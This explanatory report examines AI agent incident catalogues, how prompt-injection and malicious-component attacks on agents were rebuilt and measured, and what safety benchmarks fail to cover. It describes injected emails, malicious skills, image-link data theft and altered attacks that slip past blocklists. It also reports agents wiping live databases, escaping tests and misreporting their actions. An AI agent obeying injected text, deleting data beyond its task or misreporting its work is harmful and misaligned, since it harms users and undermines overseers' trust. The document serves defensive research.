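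The more often attacks go unrecorded, the less we can infer from a lack of recorded victims. In the invented email attack, each theft has a 0.5% chance of reaching the catalogue (5% × 20% × 50%). If the cases were independent, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none of them in the catalogue after 600 thefts. Each file deletion has a 25% chance of reaching the catalogue, so an empty record would be about as unlikely after only ten deletions. A lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks but poor evidence against quiet ones.

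A victim who notices an attack may stay silent to protect its reputation, avoid a lawsuit or keep other attackers from learning about the weakness. The public is also less likely to learn of harm that stays within a company. In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), Atherton and McGregor list harms inside private organizations among those that the database may underrepresent. They also warn that a country or sector with no records may still have had incidents.

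Cataloguers miss some public cases too. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on English summaries for some events outside English-speaking countries, so they could easily have missed a theft reported only in a Korean newspaper. They didn't record the country or the language of the sources, so nobody can tell from AIR how many cases this excluded.

Catalogues can also contain events that didn't happen as reported. Of the 253 incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected, two conflicted with their sources and seven remained unconfirmed. Another 76 needed corrections, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. False reports therefore seem to be a small problem in this collection, but we can't learn how many incidents are missing by checking the ones that were recorded.

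### Cheaper ways to steal

Recorded victims may also be few because criminals seldom attack agents. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks optimized against a particular model. Someone who wants to steal a contract can send an employee a link to a fake login page, a method that criminals already know and can also use against companies that have no AI assistant.

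This is a good reason to expect few attacks that use gradients or other elaborate searches for the right text, but a weaker reason to expect few plain-text injections, because hiding a sentence in an email takes little more effort than writing a phishing email. Supply-chain compromise is one of the easier methods, and criminals can use it against agents by publishing malicious skills and packages. The studies are also older than many of the agents now in use.

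Which attack is more worth the thief's effort can also change. Phishing relies on a person's mistake, and the hidden line on the assistant's. If only one employee in 100 uses an assistant that can send mail, phishing will reach far more potential victims. If nearly everyone uses one and a certain wording works on most of them, the thief may do better with the hidden line.

Even in a large, established series of data on ordinary computer crime, part of an apparent change in attackers' behaviour can come from a change in classification. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the US telecommunications company's annual study of breaches, found that 31% of breaches now begin with a software vulnerability, more than begin with stolen passwords. Security Point Break (2026) gives the previous year's figure as 20%. It also reports that the share for abuse of credentials fell to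 13%, but Verizon attributed part of that fall to its decision to start counting pretexting (inventing a story to gain someone's trust) separately.

### How many software flaws attackers exploit

Ordinary software is a useful comparison because companies have tracked its exploitation for years. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, found the first evidence of real-world exploitation for 495 flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVE entries published in those six months (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Most published flaws therefore have no known attack, which counts against the assumption that criminals will use whatever researchers find.

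The 1.4% compares the 495 exploited flaws with the number of newly published flaws. It is not the share of new flaws that attackers exploited, because some of the 495 became public in earlier years and attackers may yet exploit flaws published in 2026. CyberScoop reported a VulnCheck count of 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000 published in 2025, or about 1%. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study in which 5% of vulnerabilities had been observed in real attacks. All three figures are small, but they come from different ways of counting, so a reader who compared the 5% with the 1.4% might wrongly conclude that exploitation had collapsed.

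The ratio can also fall while attacks increase. It peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% but published flaws rose by 45%, so the ratio fell even though defenders had more exploited flaws to deal with. In AIR, a surge of demonstrations could lower the share of records with harm in the same way.

Even the number of exploited flaws depends on who counts them. For 2025, VulnCheck counted 884, while CISA added 245 to its list. Garrity also reports that VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws from early 2026 against vulnerable computers it runs to observe them, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. He links a large increase in exploited flaws from 2024 to companies that began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins, so some of the increase may have come from better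 record-keeping.

The 1.4% is close to the rate in AIR, where two of 199 responsible disclosures (1%) involve realized harm, but the similarity means little because AIR may record a later attack separately. A flaw can then lead to real losses while its original disclosure is still recorded as involving no realized harm. A fair comparison would follow each disclosed flaw and check for later attacks under any record.

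Attackers do exploit conventional flaws in AI products. Garrity counts 28 flaws in AI systems among the 495 and describes intruders who broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, then stole credentials and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. These attacks exploited flaws in the program and didn't require manipulating a model. They show that criminals are interested in the machines that run AI systems but provide little evidence about prompt injection.

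### Is past use a guide to future attacks?

Someone can accept that few agents have harmed anyone through prompt injection so far and still expect high risk. More companies may adopt agents and give them access to payments or customer records, which would increase both exposure and the loss from each successful attack. Criminals may also need time to learn a new method. Garrity found that, for software flaws that attackers exploited, the median delay between publication and the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days in early 2026, down from 120 in 2025. A demonstration published last month may be too recent to have led to a known crime.

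Rapid change in models and products can make old attacks less dangerous. When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 12 published injection exploits, five current models caused harm in only two of 180 sessions. A catalogue that lists those exploits without dates may exaggerate the present risk. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to assume that a product named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026.

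The reply therefore refutes the claim that attacks must stay rare, but it doesn't show that they will become common. Forecasting an increase would require evidence such as the number of agents with payment tools, the success rate of current attacks or criminals' advertisements for injection kits. Garrity's figures show that AI tools increased the number of known flaws, but attackers were not unusually likely to exploit the flaws these tools helped find. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall ratio.

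An unlikely attack may still justify precautions. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend preparing for sophisticated attacks despite their low prevalence, because their impact could be high and agents' autonomy could increase it. For example, a company whose agent can transfer all the money in a bank account would be unwise to wait for many recorded victims before deciding whether to require approval for payments.

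### What aviation and breach databases can measure

Other fields have collected incident reports for much longer, and the people who maintain these collections often acknowledge their limits. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, has accepted confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since 1976. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, offers limited immunity from enforcement action to people who report within ten days. Even so, the FAA warns that the reports cover only some of the events that occur, since some people don't know about the system or don't consider an event serious enough to report.

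Nobody investigates most aviation incident reports, and eyewitnesses make mistakes. For example, the FAA notes that experienced pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. The FAA advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. One clear account of two flight crews misunderstanding the same instruction can reveal a problem, whether it is rare or common. Similarly, a single demonstration of an attack using an email containing injected instructions can reveal a problem to the designer of an assistant.

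NASA also tried to obtain the missing denominator through a separate survey, which asked pilots how many safety-related events they had experienced and how many hours and flight legs they had flown. The National Academies describe hours and flight legs as measures of exposure for calculating rates. But Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that a review of the project had concluded its data should not be used to measure safety rates or trends. A rate is reliable only if the data on both events and exposure are reliable.

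Tasks are easier to count for agents than for pilots, because an agent's software could count them automatically instead of relying on anyone's memory. A company could record how often its assistant opened an outside email and how many messages it sent afterwards. Publishing those totals would give outsiders a much better idea of exposure than any incident catalogue does now.

Databases of data breaches have similar gaps. Verizon's *DBIR Report 2023* (2023) points out that many breaches go unreported and that victims haven't yet discovered many more. Verizon also acknowledges that its sample depends on what contributors can access, so a publicly disclosed breach is more likely to be included than a classified one. It considers many of its findings suitable for generalization but doesn't claim that they represent all breaches.

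Verizon's public breach database shows how deliberate selection can create a false trend. Verizon chose most cases at random but sought out healthcare cases and some priority incidents. In its January 2018 breakdown, specially selected healthcare cases made up 30 of the 3,885 cases for 2014 (under 1%) and 516 of the 1,996 for 2016 (26%). A reader who didn't know this could conclude that criminals had started targeting hospitals more. Verizon marks the specially selected cases so that researchers can adjust for them. Agent catalogues could do the same by recording which search led to each entry.

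### Cataloguers' interests

Several of the main catalogues and searches come from security companies. Their commercial interest is more likely to affect which products they test, which cases they look for and which results they emphasize than whether individual entries are true.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products. They had planned a correction process independent of the company, but it wasn't operating when they froze the data. They warn against using AIR to rank vendors or estimate risk, despite the obvious commercial temptation to do so. They also provide their records and code, so an outsider can check and challenge an entry, but would have to repeat the search to find what the team missed.

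A commercial interest can also favour a reassuring conclusion. VulnCheck sells a service that helps companies choose which flaws to repair, so it benefits if customers believe that only a few flaws are urgent. Garrity's conclusion that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped fits that business, though it also fits his data. VulnCheck also assigned the CVE numbers for 34 of the 495 exploited flaws that it counted. This helped defenders identify those flaws, but the company's work therefore affected both numbers in the ratio.

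Vendors of agents, by contrast, may prefer not to publicize failures. Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. A company that investigates reports and publishes its flaws may therefore have more entries than a careless competitor. If customers treated the count as a safety ranking, they would punish the company for its openness and give both companies a reason to disclose less.

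### What mandatory reporting would add

A legal duty to report could mean that fewer victims and vendors stay silent. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which places such a duty on providers of high-risk systems, has applied since 2 August 2026. But amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another, so the duty may not produce much useful data for some time.

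In the product model, Article 73 mainly raises disclosure, and only for some attacks. A provider can't report a theft that nobody has detected. Only harm triggers the duty to report, so regulators would not receive a full list of failed attacks or harmless compromises. An ordinary email assistant may not be a high-risk system. If regulators receive reports about agents in hospitals but not about agents in offices, hospital agents will look more dangerous even if they are safer.

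For 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) lists 8,019 notifications to state and federal agencies under US data-breach laws, which represent 4,080 separate events. That is a far larger collection than AIR, but counting notifications would give nearly twice the actual number of breaches in it.

The events also differed greatly in scale. Together they affected at least 375 million people, and the attack on Change Healthcare, a US health technology company, accounted for 192.7 million of them. The final notification for that attack arrived 20 months later, so a count made after one year would have included the event but not its full scale.

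Penalties and confidentiality can affect whether people comply with reporting rules. Pustozerova and colleagues compare two existing systems. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, concerns about exposing intellectual property have contributed to under-reporting. EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and promotes a "just culture", which protects people from punishment for reporting. They suggest an approach like aviation's for Article 73. It might encourage an engineer to report that an agent had deleted a customer's records, though removing too much detail would make the case hard to learn from or match with a press report.

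Regulators would still need a denominator and an estimate of the cases that providers missed. They could ask each provider for its yearly number of agent runs, then have auditors check a random sample of logs for thefts and other failures. If the auditors found 20 thefts and the provider had noticed only one, the estimated detection rate would be about 5%, with a wide margin of error. More incident reports could not supply that estimate, because they would only cover cases that somebody had noticed.

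## Rebuilding recorded attacks and checking what benchmarks cover

Although a catalogue can't give the rate of real-world attacks, testers can use its entries to rebuild an event and check whether the reported cause produces the harm. They can also compare a set of tests with the catalogue to find kinds of failure that the tests leave out.

### An incident report as a causal claim

Reports of agent incidents usually describe the damage and often suggest a cause. In the Replit case, the suggested cause of the deletion was a database shared by the agent's development work and the live site. But a careless model or a misunderstood task could have led to the same deletion, and each cause would need a different fix. Wang, Alam and colleagues therefore treat a report as a causal claim with five parts and test it with a controlled experiment.

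| Part of the claim | Replit rebuild |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a broken search in a demo application |
| Environment | A code repository during a freeze on changes |
| Hazard | The application's tests use the live database |
| Action | The agent runs the tests to check its repair |
| Harm | Live records disappear |

They build two offline versions of the environment. In the incident version, running the tests recreates a table in the live database and wipes 1,206 records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database. The agent has the same task and the same reason to run the tests in both versions, so the control lacks only the reported cause of the incident.

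For a model M, the effect of the hazard H on the harm h is

τ_M = P(h | do(H)) − P(h | do(¬H)).

The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in place, and the second is the probability when the experimenter removes it. The "do" matters because companies that share a live database with their tests may also be careless in other ways, so comparing them with other companies could mislead. If a model wiped the records in five of ten incident sessions and one of ten control sessions, the estimated effect would be 40 percentage points.

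A rebuild has to meet five conditions:

- **The hazard is reachable.** A script written to act recklessly must cause the harm in the incident version. Otherwise no model could fail the test.
- **The harm needs the hazard.** The same reckless behaviour must do no harm in the control.
- **The two versions differ only in the hazard.** A program compares their files, tools and prompts.
- **Ordinary work leads to the hazard.** Running the tests after a repair is a normal step, and the rebuild must not add stronger pressure than the report describes.
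- **The rebuild is faithful to the report.** Each element comes from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults where these are silent.

If the first three conditions hold, the difference between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that rebuild. The last two determine how far the result applies to the original Replit incident, since a rebuild could meet the first three without matching what happened there.

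Agents sometimes misreport what they did, so a program checks the files, database rows, sent mail and network log to decide whether harm occurred. In the Replit rebuild, the five models tested wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varies greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, wiped nothing in 60 further sessions. The experiment supports the claim that a shared database can lead an agent to delete live data, but it can't establish that this was the cause at Replit, where the model and the earlier conversation may have been different.

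### Results of the 108 replications

Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. They generally ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each condition. Harm occurred in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. Most controls kept the task and removed only the hazard, so the hazards account for nearly all of this harm.

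They judged each replication by pooling the five models and using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the hazard had no effect. They rated 32 replications as supported because the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another 23 were suggestive, with some harm but too little for significance. In 51, no incident session caused harm, and the remaining two caused harm but had no control.

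With so few sessions, a suggestive result may still reflect a real effect. If three of 15 incident sessions and none of 15 control sessions ended in harm, the test would give a probability of 0.11 even before the correction. Seeing no harm in 15 sessions is also weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

Whether harm occurred depended much more on the incident than on the model. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. The team rebuilt at least one incident from each of 38 combinations of setting and cause, preferring well-documented cases, and added others that they could build with the same tools. A different selection would give different averages, so the averages of 18% to 33% are not the failure rates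 of agents in ordinary use.

The controls showed that the hazard matters, so Wang, Alam and colleagues next tested why agents run into it. They took replications in which a model had usually caused harm and added a note after each tool's output. When the note described the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database", harm fell to one of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. With an irrelevant note of the same length, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. Many of the failures therefore seem to happen because the agent does not connect an ordinary step with its result. Such a note can defend only against a hazard that somebody has already identified.

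Some incidents are too complicated to rebuild completely. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the team tested only how the agents began to coordinate. They gave tasks to 70 agents and withheld a necessary key from half of them. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted. This result supports part of the explanation for the incident, but the later break-in depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems that an offline test could not reproduce.

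### What the 89% figure includes

Wang, Alam and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. They count a replication as successful if any model caused harm in at least one incident session, and the figure includes older models and later repairs.

| Stage | Newly reproduced | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Five current models, original builds | 57 | 57 of 108 (53%) |
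| Older or weaker models, original builds | 23 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Later rounds, after changes to the builds | 16 | 96 of 108 (89%) |

The second row contains mistakes that the five current models did not repeat. One is the large cryptocurrency transfer by Lobstar Wilde, which the team reproduced with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. In the third row, three replications worked once the agent had more turns, and eight worked after the team restored a product detail that the report had left out.

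The team made each change to the controls as well, so a change that made harm easier would have affected both versions. But they kept revising a build until some model caused harm or no permissible change remained, so an incident that did not reproduce at first had several chances to count as a success. The 89% is a reasonable measure of how many incidents they could turn into a working demonstration, but 53% is the better figure for how many still affect current models in the original builds.

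Twelve replications never worked. Seven of these involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the reports contained little about what had led the agent to the harmful step. Three involved agents escaping from tests, but the rebuilt tasks gave the agent no reason to escape. The other two were EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP attack. In both, Claude Haiku 4.5 described the injected requests as attacks and refused them.

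### Hostile instructions and hostile components

The harm rates differed greatly between attacks that use text the agent reads and attacks that use a tool or package the agent installs.

| Incident sessions with harm | Untrusted instructions (43 replications) | Untrusted components (13) | All attacks (60) | No attacker (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 13% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% | 16% | 20% |
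| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% | 26% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 32% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 37% | 29% |

A model can learn to distrust a command in a stranger's email, but a malicious skill is harder to refuse because the user has asked the agent to install it and the harmful step may look like part of the installation. GPT-5.6-luna ran one malicious installer 28 times in 30 repeated sessions.

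Part of the difference comes from the design of the tests. In two of the component replications, a hostile mail server copied every message to the attacker, so any agent that sent mail would fail. These tests measure what the component does more than what the model chooses. The defender's loss would be the same, but a better model would not prevent it, whereas a check outside the model can. When an attacker changed a tool after the user had approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions if the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 if it applied to a hash of the tool's description, a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the text does.

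Wang, Alam and colleagues emphasize that incidents without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models. This holds when only untrusted instructions are counted as attacks. When malicious components and other attacks are also counted, incidents without an attacker caused more harm than attacks for only two of the five models.

### Why the failed injections don't prove the products safe

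Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 12 published injection exploits. At first, none of the five current models caused harm in 11 of them. Improvements in the models probably explain some of this. The team later revised and reran eight of the 12. The older GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in five of those eight, while each current model caused harm in zero to four.

But the injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the other 58 did not test whether the model would refuse it. Four of the exploits also relied on the product's interface automatically loading images linked in the agent's reply, which sent the victim's data to the attacker without a click. In a rebuild without this feature, a model could write the malicious link and the program would still record no theft.

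Published reports seldom include the model's version, the system prompt or the earlier conversation. A vendor can't infer from a failed rebuild that its product is safe, because the rebuild may lack a feature of the product that makes the attack work. A successful rebuild doesn't prove that the product is vulnerable either, since the product may have a filter that the rebuild lacks. Wang, Alam and colleagues ran ten replications in two real products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and found about as much harm as in their own test program. But all ten involved destructive actions, so the comparison doesn't cover prompt injection.

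A real attacker can also change a message that doesn't work. The team tested this for some defences by keeping the harmful action and altering its form. With checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of forbidden actions, GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in six of 154 sessions with the original attacks and 17 of 76 with the altered ones. One check blocked a list of pages on a website, and the altered attack put the data on a page that wasn't on the list.

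### Errors in the records and the rebuilds

A rebuilt attack can only be as accurate as the record it is based on. Wang, Alam and colleagues made 76 corrections to their 253 draft records, a rate of 30%. Such errors may not matter to someone counting incidents, but a wrong model name can lead a tester to rebuild the wrong system. The 30% rate applies to this team's first drafts, not to AIR or other catalogues.

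Models built most of the experiment, so the team checked their work by having a second model rebuild 11 incidents from the records without seeing the first versions. The overall results were similar, with harm in 11 of 30 sessions for the new builds and 11 of 33 for the old ones. But results on whether an incident repeated matched for only six of the 11 incidents. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any one incident, and a company worried about a particular incident would need to rebuild it more than once.

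Together with the other checks, the automated reviewers rejected all eight faulty builds in one trial, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. In another trial, the team inserted 80 sentences that each added a rule or pressure missing from the report, and the automated fidelity check missed 14 of them. Seven of the replications that reproduced had no control that differed only in the hazard. Five of these seven are among the 32 supported results, so a difference other than the hazard may explain part of their effect.

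The labels have a similar margin of error, because one author agreed with them on all 30 incidents, which is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. Using a program to decide whether harm occurred prevents a model from explaining away a failure, but models still influence the decision because a model also wrote the program.

### InjecAgent and the attacks it leaves out

Testers can also use a catalogue without rebuilding any attacks, by checking which kinds of recorded event a benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing systems) contains. Kumar and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 indirect prompt injection cases. Each case pairs one of 17 tools that a user might call with one of 62 attacks, which arrives in the tool's response.

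AIR has 12 categories of attack surface, the part or type of system involved in an event. Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent's tools to the products they most resemble:

| Attack surface | Share of InjecAgent | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 18% | 186 |
| Browser agent | 41% | 434 |
| Enterprise assistant | 41% | 434 |
| Nine other surfaces | 0% | 0 |

The missing surfaces include memory stores, MCP servers, skills and multi-agent systems. Three out of 12 surfaces is a generous count, because all the cases run in one generic test program. A strict reading would put them all under a single surface, agent frameworks. The large number of cases doesn't broaden the coverage, since adding another tool to InjecAgent would produce 62 more cases without adding a new attack.

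Every InjecAgent case also involves an attacker, whereas AIR includes 92 failures without one. That is reasonable for a prompt injection benchmark, but it limits what a vendor can claim from a good score. An agent could ignore the hostile instructions in all 1,054 cases and still delete a live database on its own. Testing for that would mean varying the agent's workload, permissions and the state of its systems, without any hostile text.

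*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found the same gap. The benchmarks disproportionately test risks imposed from outside the agent over those that arise within it.

### Combinations that nine benchmarks miss

Chang and colleagues used their nine dimensions to compare nine prompt-injection benchmarks. Each dimension has two values, so any two dimensions can combine in four ways. For example, an attack can be visible or hidden, and either kind can be conditional or unconditional. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, so there are 36 × 4 = 144 combinations to look for.

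Nineteen of the 144 combinations of categories (13%) appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Most of the gaps involve rarer categories, such as hidden attacks, multi-part attacks and attacks on an agent's memory. Of the 36 combinations that join two rarer categories, 15 (42%) are missing.

Size is again a poor guide to coverage. One of the nine, LLMail-Inject, contains 208,095 distinct attack texts from a competition, but they all belong to four scenarios. If every combination were feasible, six well-chosen attacks would be enough to cover all 144 pairs. Even full coverage would guarantee little, because a single case marks a pair as covered, and an agent may pass that case by luck.

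The 13% figure probably understates the problem for most developers. Chang and colleagues deliberately included specialized benchmarks, some of which were built to test one rare category, and a developer who runs only one or two benchmarks will miss more. Some labels are also incomplete. For example, AgentDojo doesn't specify whether the agent's system trusts the source of an injection.

Filling a gap in a benchmark can change how well a defence appears to work. In the earlier experiment with 40 office tasks, the original attacks couldn't be used to compare four added defences, because GPT-5.6-Luna resisted every attack even without a defence. The rewritten attacks made a comparison possible, because seven succeeded without a defence. Only one succeeded against CaMeL, which separates the agent's planning from the untrusted data, and three against PromptArmor, which has a model remove injected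 instructions. The agent completed 90% of its users' tasks with PromptArmor but only 27.5% with CaMeL, so CaMeL would be of little use to many offices. CaMeL was safer in this test, but the difference between one successful attack and three is small with 40 cases.

The size of a gap also depends on the scheme used to measure it. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks from 932 papers into a grid of four targets and six techniques. They found that InjecAgent, AgentDojo and HarmBench (a benchmark of harmful requests to models) together cover at most six of the 24 cells. None of the three covers attacks that disrupt a service, such as those that make a model produce huge amounts of text.

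Iyer and colleagues, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, put InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells of their grid, though they describe the three benchmarks as having no cells in common. One of those cells, theft of information through indirect injection, contains no attacks from the papers they collected, although EchoLeak seems to belong there. They instead use the tool hijacking category for attacks that require the model to act. Anyone who used the empty cell to decide what to test would overlook one of the best-known attacks on agents.

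Coverage also does not measure how well each case tests an agent. Wang, Li and colleagues found that in many prompt-injection benchmarks, the user's request alone determines what the agent should do next, whereas in real work the next step often depends on what the agent has just read. An attacker can therefore succeed on these benchmarks with a fixed template. Four of the five benchmarks they examined judge success mainly by simple matching, for example of a function call or the final state. The researchers recommend checking the agent's whole sequence of actions, which could reveal that it reached the right result in an unsafe way.

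### Why catalogue counts make poor weights

For AIR, Kumar and colleagues reject giving the most common attacks in the catalogue the most weight in a benchmark. If the weights were based on the records in which a generative agent acted, 22% of the score would depend on records from one research site, Embrace the Red.

ROGUE-AI's collection has the same problem. Prompt injection caused 82 of its 199 incidents (41%), but only two of the 72 with harm in the wild (3%). A benchmark designer could cite the collection to justify giving prompt injection either a high or a low weight.

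The choice of weighting can change which model looks safer. ROGUE-AI has 82 incidents with untrusted instructions and 21 with untrusted components. For each of two models, the table combines the harm rates for these two categories, weighted first by incident count and then equally.

| | GPT-5.6-luna | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from untrusted instructions | 7% | 0% |
| Harm from untrusted components | 49% | 62% |
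| Average weighted by incidents | 16% | 13% |
| Average with equal weights | 28% | 31% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safer with the first set of weights, and GPT-5.6-luna looks safer with the second. If researchers published another 50 prompt-injection demonstrations, Claude's position would improve further under the first set.

Real benchmarks disagree in a similar way. When Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, the rankings had a concordance of 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Random rankings would average about 0.25. The four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, and a model may resist one well and another badly, so the benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong. But a single safety score would depend heavily on how its designer combined the benchmarks' results.

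A catalogue is more useful for choosing tests than for weighting them. One well-documented deletion is enough reason to test whether an agent will delete live data, even if such reports are rare. The company that will use the agent should set the weights. If its assistant can't install skills or connect to new tools, malicious components should get almost no weight, even though they caused the most harm in ROGUE-AI's tests. Indirect injection should count heavily if the assistant regularly reads mail from strangers and can send files, even if the catalogues record few victims.
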